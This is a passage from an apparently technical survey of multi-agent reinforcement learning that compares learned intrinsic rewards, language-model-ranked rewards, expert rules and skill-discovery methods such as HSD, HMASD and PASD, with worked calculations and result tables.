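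Other researchers have changed how the intrinsic reward enters training. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) replaces the fixed sum of team and intrinsic rewards with a network that combines them differently as the situation changes, and reports better results than several existing methods in StarCraft. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) uses a central module that ranks the agents' current actions and rewards each agent by rank to make them compete. The intrinsic reward reflects only this ranking, and constraints on the outer level are meant to keep the objective equivalent to the original one.

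### Capture the Flag and a population of rewards

DeepMind used selection instead of gradients to learn rewards for Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. A player captures the flag by taking it from the opponents' base and carrying it home while their own team's flag is there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

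Each player takes 4,500 actions in a match that produces a single result. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, report that agents rewarded only for that result learned nothing. The game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag. Each agent had its own table with one weight per event, and its learning algorithm maximised the discounted sum of the weighted events. A slower process changed the weights to make the agent's team win more often:

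1. Thirty agents played two-a-side matches on randomly generated maps, with teammates and opponents of roughly similar skill.
2. At intervals, the system compared an agent with another from the population. It used their ratings to estimate how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other.
3. If the gap was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, its 13 weights and its training settings.
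4. The system then changed copied values by 20%, up or down, each with a probability of 5%. The agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

The preprint gives the threshold for copying as 70%, but its wording is ambiguous. Presumably the weaker agent copied the stronger one when the stronger would win at least 70% of matches. By the rating formula, the two agents' ratings differ by about 74 points at that threshold.

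The weights changed slowly. If each weight has an independent 5% chance of changing, about half of all copies (0.95^13 = 51%) inherit all 13 weights unchanged. Doubling a weight takes four 20% increases (1.2⁴ = 2.07). Still, the events the agents valued changed over 450,000 games. The weight for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. The agents also defended their home base more often towards the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

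The system selected for winning, so it would replace an agent that piled up tags but lost its matches, however high the agent's own reward. In Roller Champions, such selection would have replaced the agents that skated on walls, but only if the population contained an agent that still scored goals. Jaderberg and colleagues call the selection greedy because it favours whatever wins now and may discard a set of weights that would have worked better later. They also had difficulty keeping the population diverse.

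In tournaments with 40 human players on maps new to everyone, a team of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two trained agents. Two professional games testers then practised against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on a single map, they could win consistently by learning the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. Some of the agents' advantage came from accuracy and reaction time. They hit 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559. They still won more often than people did when their accuracy was reduced to the human level.

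Agents trained by self-play, with Quake's own points as their reward, stopped improving below the level of strong human players. Besides learned rewards, the full agents had a population to play against and a network with memory that worked at two speeds. The gap between the two kinds of agent is therefore evidence for the combination, and doesn't show how much the learned rewards contributed on their own.

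### Rewards from a language model's rankings

Evolution and gradients both need the team to succeed sometimes. A language model can judge an agent's move before anyone has succeeded. SAMA used one to write subgoals and the programs that check them. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, instead ask a model which of two situations is better from one agent's point of view. Their method, LCA, has five steps:

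1. Play until the team completes the task, and describe in words each state in which the team reward was not zero. Positive rewards mark the key stages and negative ones mark what to avoid.
2. Sample pairs of consecutive states, s and s′. For each agent, label that agent "ego" and the others "teammate".
3. Ask the model whether the ego agent's action helped the team. If so, s′ ranks above s for that agent, and otherwise s ranks above s′.
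4. Train a network σ_i for agent i so that the probability of ranking s′ above s is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = σ_i(s′) − σ_i(s).
5. Use d as agent i's reward for moving from s to s′, or 0 if the agent stayed still.

If one agent helps and another does harm in the same step, separate rankings let the reward go up for the first and down for the second.

Asking the same question several times also makes the reward reflect the model's confidence. If the model picks s′ in nine answers out of ten, the best-fitting d for that pair alone is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If it picks s′ in seven out of ten, d is 0.85, and if its answers are evenly split, d is 0. A model that guesses therefore does little harm, but one that is wrong nine times out of ten gives a good move a reward of −2.2.

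The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover this reward, although the two look similar. The guarantee applies to a term added to another reward, and the published formula has only the difference d. The exception for staying still also means that gains and losses no longer always cancel over a loop. Suppose agent i stands still while a teammate moves away, and σ_i falls by 0.2. Agent i loses nothing, but if it then moves and σ_i rises by 0.2, it gains 0.2. The pair could repeat this, and agent i would profit each time. Nothing in the experiments suggests that agents did so.

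Lin and colleagues tested LCA in three small games, using three random seeds. In Two-Switch, two agents must trigger two switches to open a door. In Victim-Rubble, one agent clears rubble and the other heals victims, one of whom lies behind two pieces of rubble. In Pistonball, five pistons move a ball to the left. The rankings came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (the larger one compressed), and a hand-written rule.

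| Source of the rankings | Two-Switch | Victim-Rubble | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Best possible return | Best possible, slightly slower than GPT-4o | Best possible |
| GPT-4o | Best possible | Best possible | Useful policies, but slower |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Slow; best possible with two queries per pair | Best possible | Best possible |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Failed | Best possible | Best possible |

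The hand-written rule was slower in Victim-Rubble because of a flaw its designers had overlooked. The rule always ranked the blocking rubble first, even when the agent was passing a harmless piece the agent would have to come back for.

Teams trained on the team reward did worse than teams trained with LCA in all three games, and so did teams with simple hand-written individual rewards in the two games that had them. QMIX, value-decomposition networks and LIIR were also behind LCA when training stopped. But Lin and colleagues note that QMIX and value-decomposition networks learn much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, and none of these comparisons ran that long. The results show that LCA learns quickly, but not how well the other methods would have done with more training.

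A robustness test flipped some of the hand-written rule's rankings at random. In Two-Switch, when rankings were 70% correct, one ranking per pair trained no useful policy, but four per pair trained some. This is because the majority of four independent answers is wrong only 8% of the time, and the 26% of pairs that tie give a reward near 0. A real model's mistakes are not independent, though. GPT-4o had trouble with the physics of Pistonball, and a model with that kind of trouble may well give the same wrong answer every time.

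### Adding rules from experts

Wu and colleagues' method, LIGHT, starts from rules about what a sensible player does. For example, under one rule for a small StarCraft battle, an agent with fewer than 15 health points, or with no enemy to attack, should most probably move. The rules give probabilities instead of fixed actions because the knowledge behind them is uncertain and covers only some situations. Each agent's intrinsic reward is minus the distance between the rule's action preferences and the agent's own, so it is 0 for full agreement and negative otherwise. LIGHT adds the average of these rewards to the team reward and trains the team on the sum with a QMIX-style method.

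When rewards were rare, LIGHT beat all five rival methods in four StarCraft battles and finished ahead in two foraging tasks. In one battle, its agents followed the rules 85% of the time and needed 21.6 steps on average, against 71% and 25.1 steps for QMIX. In another, they followed the rules 90% of the time, against 82% for QMIX, but needed nearly as many steps (34.4 against 34.9). Performance fell when Wu and colleagues replaced the rules with random preferences, so the content of the rules mattered.

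The "human expertise" comes only partly from people. Decision trees extracted the rules from recorded games of learning agents, and the researchers selected those that agreed with human knowledge. Although LIGHT trains its agents partly on the team reward, nothing in its published training objective changes a rule that makes the team lose a battle. An injured agent would still lose reward for attacking once more, even if that attack could win the battle.

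### What the designer still has to get right

A learned reward can still be misspecified if the system adjusts it using the wrong measure. Of the two defenders discussed earlier, A steals the ball and passes it on, while B makes more steals but costs the team goals. Suppose a large weight on steals produces B and a small one produces A. A system that adjusts the weight by goal difference will choose the small one. This is an advantage over a fixed skill reward, because no person has to find the exploit. But if the same system adjusts the weight by the number of steals, it will choose the large one and produce B.

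The team reward has to be right, and errors in it do more harm when the learning system is better. In the highway-merging task of Pan and colleagues, individual rewards learned from mean speed would probably help the cars learn even sooner to stop on the ramp. Capture the Flag is an easy case because the team reward is for winning the match, which is what the designers wanted.

The people building the system make other choices too:

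| Method | What training adjusts | What people choose, besides the team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One weight per agent | The exploration bonus that it multiplies |
| LIIR | An intrinsic reward for each agent at every step | λ and the design of the networks |
| Capture the Flag | 13 weights per agent | The events that can earn a reward |
| LCA | A score for each state from an agent's viewpoint | The prompts and the language model |
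| LIGHT | The agents' agreement with the rules | The rules and how much they count |

These choices limit what a system can correct. Liu and colleagues' agents could learn to explore or to stay, but no value of θ rewards an agent for keeping close to its partner. In Capture the Flag, multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 never changes its sign, so an event that starts as a reward can't become a penalty. If a useful behaviour, such as scouting ahead, earns no game points, no set of weights can reward it directly.

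In LCA, the designer's knowledge goes into the prompt. The Victim-Rubble prompt specifies which rubble blocks the only way to a victim, and that the healer should first help victims it can reach. A designer who knows that much has already solved most of the coordination problem and written the solution in English instead of as a reward function. LCA uses the team reward only to describe the task, so a consistent error in the rankings stays in each agent's learned reward even if the team keeps failing. Gradients or selection could correct such an error, as long as the team sometimes succeeds.

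Someone must also decide how much each kind of reward counts. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines the environment's reward with two intrinsic rewards, one learned for the task and one that does not depend on it. The researchers tried combinations of three weights that add up to 1, and the best had two weights of 0.495 and one of 0.01. This method replaces writing a reward with searching over weights, which requires a reliable team score and many training runs.

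A learned reward may also stop being useful when the agents change. The exploration bonus helped planners that could not plan far ahead. If a designer later gives the same agents more computing time but keeps the bonus, the agents may waste moves on empty corridors they could have ruled out by planning. For the same reason, another team cannot simply reuse a learned reward. After a change of agents or teammates, the designer would have to learn the reward again or at least retest it against the team reward.

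## Discovering skills without a reward for each

Methods that learn an agent's reward still start from something a person has chosen, such as 13 game events or a prompt describing the task. Skill discovery requires less from the designer, who decides how many skills there are and how long each one lasts. Training determines what the skills do.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

The usual method gives the agent a label, such as a number from 1 to 4, along with its observation. A second network, the decoder, predicts the label from the agent's behaviour. The agent's intrinsic reward rises with the probability the decoder assigns to the correct label, so the agent learns a distinguishable behaviour for each label without anyone having to define what the labels mean.

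*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of research on agents that make decisions at several levels, gives the standard form of this reward. An agent with label z that reaches state s earns

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the chance of drawing that label and q(z|s) is the probability that the decoder gives to it. Take four equally likely labels and logarithms to base 2. If the decoder gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the agent earns log₂(0.9/0.25) = 1.85 bits. If the decoder has no idea and gives 0.25, the agent earns 0, and at 0.1 it loses 1.3 bits.

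On average, this reward is at most the mutual information between labels and states, and it gets closer to that as the decoder improves:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the agent act, which is 2 bits for four equally likely labels. H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains after observing S.

### Distinct but useless

Mutual information can never exceed H(Z), the entropy of the skill label. If there are four equally likely labels, a footballer could step left under label 1, right under label 2, forward under label 3 and back under label 4, and then stand still. The decoder can always identify the label, so the player earns the maximum reward of 2 bits and would earn no more by learning to tackle, pass and shoot.

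*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) makes this argument about agents that work with a partner, and tests it in Overcooked, where each soup delivered earns 20 points. Agents trained with DIAYN first learned skills from a decoder reward, then learned to use them for the task. With unfamiliar partners, their average scores in five kitchens ranged from 1 to 34 points, compared with 37 to 138 for agents without separate skills. *COLLIE* (2026) adds that maximising mutual information does not encourage exploration and may produce agents that hardly move.

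Adding labels raises the chance that some skill will be useful. But Yang and colleagues point out that it also multiplies the joint choices a team has to explore. To address this, they let the team reward shape the skills too.

### HSD, step by step

Their method, Hierarchical learning with Skill Discovery (HSD), trains the two-level footballers described earlier:

1. Every ten steps, all three players pick one of four skills at the same time, each from its own observation. QMIX trains these choices on the team reward.
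2. After each ten-step segment, the decoder receives a record of the player's movement and gives a probability to each skill.
3. The low-level policy learns from a mixture of the team reward and the decoder's probability for the skill that the player had chosen.
4. After every 100 training matches, the team plays 20 test matches. If it wins more than 70% of them, the weight on the team reward falls by 0.01.

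The low-level reward for a ten-step segment is

R_L = α × (team reward over the segment) + (1 − α) × (decoder's probability for the chosen skill).

The weight α starts at 1.0, when only the team reward counts, and cannot fall below 0.6. This is meant to let players first learn to do useful things and then to do them in recognisable ways.

Suppose α has fallen to 0.8 and a player has chosen skill 2. The table shows the player's reward in four cases, ignoring discounting and the tiny reward for each step with the ball.

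| | Decoder gives skill 2 a probability of 0.25 | Decoder gives skill 2 a probability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The team wins the ball (+0.1) | 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 | 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22 |
| The team does not win the ball | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 | 0 + 0.14 = 0.14 |

The player earns the most by both helping and being recognisable. But at this value of α, being recognisable without helping already earns slightly more (0.14) than helping without being recognisable (0.13). At α = 0.95, helping alone earns clearly more than being recognisable alone (0.11 against 0.04).

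The mixture can also reward a player for delaying a goal, a loop of the kind found in hand-written rewards. A goal ends the match and so stops the decoder rewards. At α = 0.6, a player whose skill the decoder recognises perfectly can collect 0.4 every ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, those rewards are worth up to 0.4/(1 − 0.99^10), or about 4.2, compared with 0.6 for an immediate goal. By the same calculation, prolonging the match can earn more than scoring immediately whenever α is below about 0.91. This applies only to the low-level policy, since the high-level policy learns from the team reward alone.

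There is no sign that the players did this. Only 15% of HSD's matches ended in a draw, fewer than for QMIX, possibly because α never fell very far. The final HSD teams won 46% of their matches, and a team with that win rate would win at least 15 of 20 test matches less than 1% of the time. α would then fall about four times over the 500 tests in a training run, to 0.96. It may have fallen further if the teams won more often earlier in training and got worse as it fell. Yang and colleagues do not report α's final value, so it is unclear how much the decoder contributed.

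### What the four skills came to do

Yang and colleagues examined one trained HSD team over 100 matches and found four distinct styles:

| Skill | What players did with it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moved up the pitch to begin an attack |
| 1 | Stayed near the opponents' goal and made the most shots |
| 2 | Stayed near their own goal and made steals |
| 3 | Stayed near the opponents' goal and scored the most goals |

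Players mostly used skill 2 when the other side had the ball. Teammates also chose skills that complemented one another. In one match, a player stayed back with skill 2 while its two teammates attacked with skills 1 and 3. Sometimes one player waited near the goal for a rebound while another shot from a distance. A coach could also restrict a player to one skill, which is not possible with an ordinary policy.

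These skills needed the team reward. In a comparison with five training runs per method, a variant without it won least often. (Presumably only the low level lacked this reward, since the high level has no other.) Recognisable skills were not enough to make players useful, as expected from the argument about mutual information.

### Wins, losses and unfamiliar teammates

Yang and colleagues say that HSD learned faster than QMIX and that the two methods' final win rates were within the margin of error. Their results for the final teams fit that claim less well. Each entry gives the percentages of matches won and lost against the scripted opponents, and the rest were draws. Independent learners each learned alone from the team reward, without skills.

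| Teammates | HSD | QMIX | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ones they trained with | 46 won, 39 lost | 55 won, 23 lost | 36 won, 46 lost |
| One scripted | 49 won, 45 lost | 48 won, 44 lost | 32 won, 54 lost |
| Two scripted | 52 won, 45 lost | 45 won, 51 lost | 37 won, 58 lost |

With their usual teammates, the QMIX teams' win rate was 9 percentage points higher than the HSD teams', and their loss rate was 16 points lower. The reported errors are 3 or 4 points, so chance could plausibly explain the gap in wins but is unlikely to explain the gap in losses. A match ends with the first goal, so these rates mean that QMIX scored 32 more goals than it conceded per 100 matches, while HSD scored only 7 more.

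HSD did cope better than QMIX with unfamiliar teammates. When scripted players replaced two of the team's three players, HSD's lead in goals stayed at 7 per 100 matches, while QMIX went from 32 ahead to 6 behind. HSD's win rate rose from 46% to 52%, but its loss rate also rose by 6 points.

Yang and colleagues suggest that HSD adapts well because its low-level policies learn independently, whereas QMIX trains the whole team together. That can't be the full explanation, because the independent learners also did much worse with scripted teammates. The scripted teammates may also be responsible for most of the team's success. If they play like the scripted opponents, three of them would win about as often as they lose, so a single HSD player would add only a little.

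### The hand-written rewards won most often

The variant with two hand-written skill rewards won more often than any other method. It used the same two-level design as HSD, in which the team reward trains the choice between skills. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two-level design is strong and that skill discovery could be improved.

The result weakens the practical case for discovering skills in this game, because both rewards took little expertise to write and caused no visible harm. A defender could still have exploited the steal reward, but a high-level policy trained on the team reward can learn to stop choosing a skill that hurts the team, as long as another skill still works. The match also ends at the first goal, which limits how long a player can keep collecting steals.

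Part of the gap may come from credit assignment, which was easier with the hand-written rewards because they went to the player that made the steal or scored the goal, whereas HSD's low-level players shared the team reward. A fairer test would have given both versions individual credit. Yang and colleagues also did not report how the hand-written version played with unfamiliar teammates, where HSD did best.

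*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), a study of a combat game, also found that hand-written knowledge can work well. A team following a behaviour tree, a set of decision rules, won 72% of 1,000 matches against agents that learned single-level policies. Trained agents whose skills were chosen by a language model won 67% against the same opponents. The single-level agents had the best ratio of kills to deaths but lost most of these matches.

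### What the designer still chose

HSD saves the designer from writing a reward for each skill, but leaves several other choices:

| Choice | Setting in the experiments | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of skills | Four, and also eight | With eight, three skills focused on shots and rebounds and two on steals |
| Duration of a skill | Ten steps | Teams did worse with five steps than with ten or twenty |
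| Input to the decoder | Changes in the player's own observation, and possession | It limits what counts as a different skill |
| Fall of α | Steps of 0.01, above a 70% win rate | Larger steps did worse, and a 40% threshold made training unstable |
| Team reward | Goals, plus bonuses for possession | It rewards steals even when no goal follows |

Yang and colleagues gave the decoder changes in position instead of positions, so a player standing still at one end of the pitch looks the same as one standing still at the other. This prevents the system from learning several skills that differ only in where a player stands still. They also left out the positions of the other players. A skill such as marking the nearest opponent may be hard to recognise, because the player's path depends on an opponent whose position the decoder doesn't receive. The method also leaves out skills that two or more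 players perform together.

Skill 2, stealing, emerged without a reward of its own, but the team reward already included a bonus for steals. An experiment that rewarded only goals would have shown whether players discover defending without that bonus.

### HMASD and rewards only for winning

Yang, Yang and colleagues tried tasks with no such bonuses in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery* (2023). Their method, HMASD, discovers skills for the team as well as for each agent. They also wanted to avoid a weakness of HSD: players in similar positions may pick the same skill because each chooses from its own observation.

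In HMASD, a central network first picks a skill for the whole team, then one for each agent in turn. It bases each choice on the earlier ones, so the second agent's skill can complement the first's. The agents then act on their own until the next assignment, usually 25 steps later. Yang, Yang and colleagues compare this reassignment to a basketball coach calling a timeout. The team therefore needs central control at intervals even after training.

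Two decoders supply the intrinsic reward. One estimates the team skill from the state of the whole game, and the other estimates an agent's skill from that agent's observation and the team skill. Each agent's reward per step is

λ_e × team reward + λ_D × log(probability of the team skill) + λ_d × log(probability of the agent's skill).

In a StarCraft battle with three soldiers on each side, the three weights were 100, 0.1 and 0.5, and there were three skills of each kind. If both decoders do no better than chance, each assigns the correct skill a probability of 1/3, and the agent loses 0.6 × ln 3 = 0.66 per step. If both assign it a probability of 1, the agent loses nothing. A win earns 100, more than the 66 an agent would lose over a 100-step battle with both decoders at chance. HMASD also avoids HSD's incentive to prolong the match, because its decoder terms are never positive.

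The method is well suited to a small puzzle in which two agents on an 8-by-8 grid must collect a red and a blue diamond. Each diamond is available only while an agent stands on the button of the same colour, and the team earns nothing until it has both diamonds. With λ_e set to 0, the low-level policies learned from the decoders alone, while the central network still learned from the team reward. The two team skills became "collect blue" and "collect red", and the four individual skills became going to each of the two diamonds and two buttons. Distinct behaviour was useful here because the grid contains little besides the diamonds and buttons. The designers had also chosen numbers of skills that fit the puzzle.

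The main tests were three StarCraft battles, with a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. HMASD learned to win, while two strong standard methods, MAPPO and MAT, made no progress. A third method, which sets subgoals from past experience, succeeded in one of the three battles. With the usual hand-written rewards for damage and health, MAT and MAPPO win almost every battle. These results support using HMASD when nobody has written progress rewards, but they give no reason to discard good ones.

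Ordinary methods can also learn from sparse rewards in some settings. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) tested MAPPO on a newer, more random version of the StarCraft tasks. With five agents, MAPPO ended up winning more often on average than the study's proposed goal-reaching method, but the goal-reaching method did better with ten. The study suggests that the randomness itself makes agents explore.

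### How many of the skills were useful

Yang, Yang and colleagues examined the individual skills HMASD had discovered in StarCraft and found that only 12 of the 50 (24%) helped the team. In one battle with three skills, agents using the first spread into an arc and all fired at the same enemy. Agents using the second went to an empty corner of the map, and those using the third moved towards the enemy but didn't attack in time.

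Those 50 skills came from 15 training runs, so on average a run produced less than one useful skill. In that battle, the team won when all three agents used only the first skill. In the successful Overcooked runs, every skill worked well by itself. The StarCraft results therefore look more like a search in which the team goes to different places under different labels until one label leads to a win. Yang, Yang and colleagues argue against this reading, noting that HMASD beat two methods with exploration bonuses, but they compared them only in Overcooked.

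HMASD still needed the intrinsic reward and failed in most of the tests without it. Removing the team reward from the low level, or assigning skills at random, also made HMASD perform much worse.

HMASD's results varied a great deal between runs. It learned meaningful behaviour in 26 of 35 runs across all seven tasks. In one kitchen, the average score was 80, with a reported spread of 98. Performance also depended heavily on the number of skills and how long each lasted, and the researchers tuned these and other settings separately for each task. A designer who moves HMASD to a new task would therefore spend some of the time saved on writing rewards on tuning instead.

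### Skills that need the whole team

HMASD's team skills involve every agent, but its reward does not favour coordination over any other recognisable behaviour. Steleac, Sridharan and Abel (2025) add a preference for coordination in *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery*. They assume that, without a task, a natural way for agents to coordinate is to become more alike in some respect, for example by gathering in the same row.

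The method first measures how spread out the team is. It estimates the state with the smallest total distance to all the agents, counting distance in steps. For three agents in columns 1, 2 and 9 of one row, that state is column 2, with a total distance of 1 + 0 + 7 = 8. The method measures spread separately for each feature of an agent's state, such as its row, column and what it is carrying.

From 500,000 steps of random play, the method then works out which patterns of spread lead to which others. This gives it several scoring functions, each of which changes gradually along long journeys between patterns. For a score e, the agents earn

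r = e(s′) − e(s)

when the state changes from s to s′. This has the same form as undiscounted potential-based shaping, so going around in a loop earns nothing. Each score produces two skills, one for raising it and one for lowering it.

Steleac and colleagues trained these skills before the task and added them to the actions of independent learners. They tested the learners in two Overcooked kitchens and in a foraging game where four agents on a 15-by-15 grid could collect an apple only if all four took part. Over ten runs per task, learners with the skills did better than learners without them in every task, and better than the other standard methods in every task except one of the kitchens.

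The foragers sometimes did worse with skills from other discovery methods than with no skills. Steleac and colleagues think this happened because those skills mostly sent agents to the edges of the grid. Their own method suits this game unusually well because it teaches agents to come together, which they must do to collect any apple. It also helped in the kitchens, where the task depends less directly on coming together.

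A few skills provided most of the benefit. In the foraging game, the largest gain came with two skills, and having more than six could make training less stable. In the kitchen, a clear improvement came with ten, and having more than twenty could make training less stable. *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Graphs* (2025) also found that a standard two-level method succeeded less often as more skills became available.

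The agents have to share their observations, and a skill starts only if every agent votes for it. If four agents each independently vote for a given skill one time in ten, it starts only once in 10,000 attempts. Steleac and colleagues saw slow learning at first, but they attribute it to a known difficulty with skills that can start anywhere.

### Skills from recorded games

Other methods look for skills in recordings of earlier play. *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) separates skills that many tasks share from skills specific to one. It trains the shared skills to help predict what happens next and to lead to high team reward, and the task-specific ones to help the agent reproduce the recorded actions. The researchers report that, without further training, their method does better than earlier ones on new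 tasks with different numbers of agents or targets. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) also trains skills by prediction, in this case of the agent's next observation.

Learning skills from recordings avoids the problem of skills that explore empty corners, because the recordings already contain purposeful play. But another method has to produce the recordings first, and training still needs the rewards stored in them.

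### Skills for an unfamiliar partner

Ahmad and colleagues designed a method, PASD, for an agent that has to work with people it has never met. The agent trains in Overcooked with a varied group of 16 partners. It receives a high intrinsic reward when its situation resembles those in which it used the same skill with different partners and differs from those in which it used other skills.

Training puts most of the emphasis on this reward at first and gradually shifts it towards the team's score, the reverse of HSD's schedule. The table gives average scores with unfamiliar trained partners. HiPT is an earlier two-level method that trains its low level only on the task's reward.

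| Kitchen | No separate skills | HiPT | PASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 137.7 | 117.9 | 165.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 90.6 | 86.2 | 145.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 83.9 | 96.0 | 101.3 |
| Counter Circuit | 51.3 | 38.1 | 57.4 |
| Forced Coordination | 36.7 | 35.6 | 46.9 |

PASD also did better than HiPT when playing with people. Nineteen participants played with both, and the average score was higher with PASD in all five kitchens, for example 198 against 136 in Asymmetric Advantages.

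It is less clear whether PASD solves the problem Ahmad and colleagues identified. By their derivation, the new reward raises a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and a summary of the state. That mutual information has the same maximum, H(Z), and an agent could reach it with small movements that look the same whoever its partner is. The skills may stay useful because PASD combines the intrinsic reward with the team reward for most of training. DIAYN learned its skills without that reward, so its low scores don't show whether PASD did better because of its new intrinsic reward or because of the team reward.

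PASD also keeps some hand-written rewards. In four of the five kitchens, the agent earns 3 points for handling an onion and loses 20 when its partner delivers a soup. That penalty cancels the 20 points the team earns for the delivery, so the agent gains only from soups it delivers itself. It could learn to compete with its partner for the delivery, like the two defenders chasing the same steal. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), which uses a similar group of partners, also gives its agents 3 points for putting an onion in the pot.
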